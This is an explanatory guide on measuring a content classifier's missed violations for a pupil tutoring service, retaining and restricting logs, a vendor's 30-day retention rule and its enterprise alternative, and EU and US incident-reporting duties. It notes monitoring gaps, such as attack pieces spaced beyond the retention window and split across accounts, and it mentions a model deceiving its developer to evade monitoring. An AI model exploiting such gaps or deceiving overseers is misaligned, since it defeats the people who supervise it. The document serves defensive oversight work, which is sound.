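A log of interventions contains correct flags and false positives but no false negatives, because an exchange that the classifier misses triggers no intervention. To estimate how many it misses, somebody has to read exchanges that it did not flag.

The estimate is better if reviewers first divide the unflagged exchanges by score and read some from each group. For each group:

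**estimated misses = exchanges in the group × violations found / exchanges read**

Suppose pupils ask the tutor 300,000 questions in a month, and the classifier flags 4,000 of them under the rule against writing graded essays. Reviewers check a sample of the flags and estimate that 3,000 are correct. They then read 1,000 of the 296,000 unflagged exchanges.

| Score | Unflagged exchanges | Read | Essays found | Estimated misses |
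|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 6,000 | 300 | 30 | 600 |
| Below 0.5 | 290,000 | 700 | 2 | 829 |
| Total | 296,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 1,429 |

The classifier caught about 3,000 of 4,429 essays and missed the other 32%. Low-scoring exchanges rarely contained an essay, but there were so many of them that they accounted for more than half of the estimated misses. A company that read only the exchanges that scored just below the threshold would have found 600 of the missed essays and put the false negative rate at 17%.

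The estimate for the low scores is very rough because it depends on two essays. The true number could plausibly be from 100 to 3,000. If reviewers read 7,000 low-scoring exchanges and found 20 essays, the estimate would still be about 829, but the range would narrow to roughly 500 to 1,300.

This method works for essays because pupils often ask for them, but requests for nerve agents are far too rare for people to find this way. The company can instead have a stronger automated reviewer read a large random sample, as OpenAI does with its agents, and ask people to check whatever it flags. The result will still be too low if both systems miss the same disguises.

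The company can also use each new classifier to check the old one. When classifier 1.6 is ready, the company can run it on the past month's unflagged exchanges and have people read those that it flags. If several contain forbidden answers, the old classifier missed them, and these misses can include kinds of attack that no tester tried. The company can run this check only if it has kept the text of the unflagged exchanges.

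### What to keep and who may read it

Pupils tell a tutor things they would not want a stranger to read, and most of them have done nothing wrong. The company should therefore separate the text from the rest of the log and delete it much sooner. It might choose these limits:

| Record | How long | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Text of unflagged exchanges | 30 days | Nobody by default, and approved reviewers for sampling |
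| Text of flagged exchanges | Until 30 days after the case closes | The assigned reviewer and anyone who handles the appeal |
| Log entries without text | 2 years | The safety team |
| Evidence about a serious incident | As long as the law or the investigation requires | Named investigators |

A pupil's code is still personal information because the school can match it to her name. The company should let reviewers see the codes but leave the list of names with the school, which can then identify a pupil who may be in danger.

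For consumer accounts, Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years and the scores its safety systems gave them for up to seven. A long record of scores can help identify someone who returns to the same subject every few months. It can also preserve a false positive after the chat that would disprove it has been deleted, so the reviewer's decision should be kept with the score.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

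Before Fable 5, some organisations used Claude under zero data retention, an arrangement in which Anthropic did not keep their prompts or the model's outputs. Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable models when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers these models.

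Storing requests helps safety because some attacks are visible only across many of them. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one works, or split a spying campaign among many sessions. Suppose someone sends 300 variations from 30 stolen accounts, ten from each. A system that stores the prompts and compares them may find the pattern in minutes, which it couldn't do if it deleted each exchange right after scoring it.

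Keeping records for thirty days is a compromise. That is long enough to catch most automated attacks, which tend to be fast, but if a patient attacker sends one harmless-looking piece of an attack every five weeks, the records will never contain two pieces at once.

By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they use it. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

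These limits did not satisfy every customer. CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure* reports that Microsoft effectively restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the rule, reportedly out of concern for customer data and confidential information. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that safety monitoring might now be visible to governments. That worry is reasonable, because storing conversations makes it possible for a government to demand them.

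Regulated companies also had practical objections. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a business that adds another holder of sensitive data has to notify its own customers and update their contracts. Some businesses must also follow rules on who may read privileged legal material or drug safety reports, and an Anthropic reviewer would not be cleared to read either.

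In September, Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of this data for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. They send any flags to the customer, whose staff review them. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1 After Enterprise Pushback* compares the design to a similar one from OpenAI.

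EFS answers the strongest privacy objections and keeps the ability to compare requests over time. It should work well against stolen credentials, because a bank whose account has been hijacked has a strong reason to act on a flag. It is weaker when the customer itself misuses the model, because the customer then reviews its own conduct. Anthropic does not explain how it would connect the parts of an attack spread over several customers' separate stores, or what happens if a customer ignores a flag.

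EFS was not yet generally available in late November 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gave 30 days as the default minimum retention period, including for Fable 5.2, and said EFS was rolling out in phases from the autumn. Until EFS is available, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their internal business applications. Anthropic has temporarily given up comparing these customers' data across requests, which it considered necessary in June, but its real-time classifiers still check their traffic.

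If the tutor company uses Fable 5, its promises to schools have to allow for the 30-day retention period. Even if the company deletes its own copies of pupils' questions, it cannot tell schools that nobody keeps them. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS blocks requests to these models from accounts set to zero retention and returns an error, so the company would notice the conflict.

### Legal duties and their dates

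The table shows the main duties on logs and incident reports as they stood in late 2026.

| Duty | Who has it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Keep automatic logs | Providers and users of high-risk AI systems in the EU | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Report serious incidents | Providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU | The same dates |
| Report serious incidents | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk in the EU | Already in force |
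| Report safety incidents under SB 53 | Frontier developers in California | Already in force |
| Report safety incidents under the RAISE Act | Large frontier developers in New York | 1 January 2027 |

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the logging rules. The earlier of the two new dates applies to uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Incident reporting is in a different chapter of the Act, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same two dates for it. Guides that give August 2026 are out of date.

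A tutor that only answers homework questions is probably not high-risk, but one that also grades pupils probably is, because Annex III includes systems that evaluate what students have learned. A high-risk system on sale before the start date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so replacing the tutor's main model could bring it under the rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, which may matter to a company that sells to state schools.

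According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs are for identifying risks, monitoring the system after its release and checking how it operates. The article specifies particular fields only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

Article 19, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, sets a different period. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* explains that the same minimum applies to organisations, such as schools, that use a high-risk system. Article 12 requires a record of relevant events and does not mention the full text of conversations. The company can therefore probably delete that text after 30 days and keep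 the rest of each entry, but it should ask a lawyer.

It also needs a way to stop automatic deletion. For systems that the EU's AI Office supervises directly, the Omnibus lets the Office order a company to keep any data needed to check compliance.

### Which events the company would have to report

2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that serious incidents under the AI Act include a death, serious harm to someone's health and a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Most entries in an intervention log are far less serious. The table applies the EU rules to five invented events.

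| Event | Would a report be due? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier blocks a request for a nerve agent | No | The safeguard worked and nobody was harmed |
| The system wrongly blocks a pupil's quiz | No | A lost answer is not serious harm |
| The tutor gives dangerous instructions, but nobody follows them | Probably not | No serious harm resulted |
| A pupil is badly hurt after following the tutor's instructions | Yes, if the tutor is high-risk | It caused serious harm to health |
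| Someone steals the parameters of a model with systemic risk | Yes, by the model's developer | It is a serious cybersecurity breach |

The third event is the easiest for the company to neglect. The company should treat it as a new finding and fix the weakness, because the next pupil may follow the instructions.

Jones Walker gives deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems, depending on the type of incident. A school that learns of a serious incident would report it to the tutor company first, then to the distributor and the national authority. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* notes that providers under the AI Office's exclusive supervision report to that Office instead of the national authority. These are mainly companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model.

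According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have separate deadlines: 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A company that deletes text after 30 days could lose its evidence before the final report is due, so it should suspend deletion as soon as it suspects a serious incident.

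The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* offers a draft form for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems. The Commission wants its approach to fit with the Common Reporting Framework of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. A shared format would make incidents easier to compare across countries. A company can complete the form quickly only if its log already contains the versions, times and actions.

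Neither of the American laws applies to the tutor company. SB 53 covers incidents such as a death or injury caused by the loss of control of a model. It also covers some in which nobody is hurt, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. Developers would not have to report an ordinary jailbreak that a classifier blocks under either law, or most of those that succeed, so regulators will learn little from these reports about how often safeguards fail.
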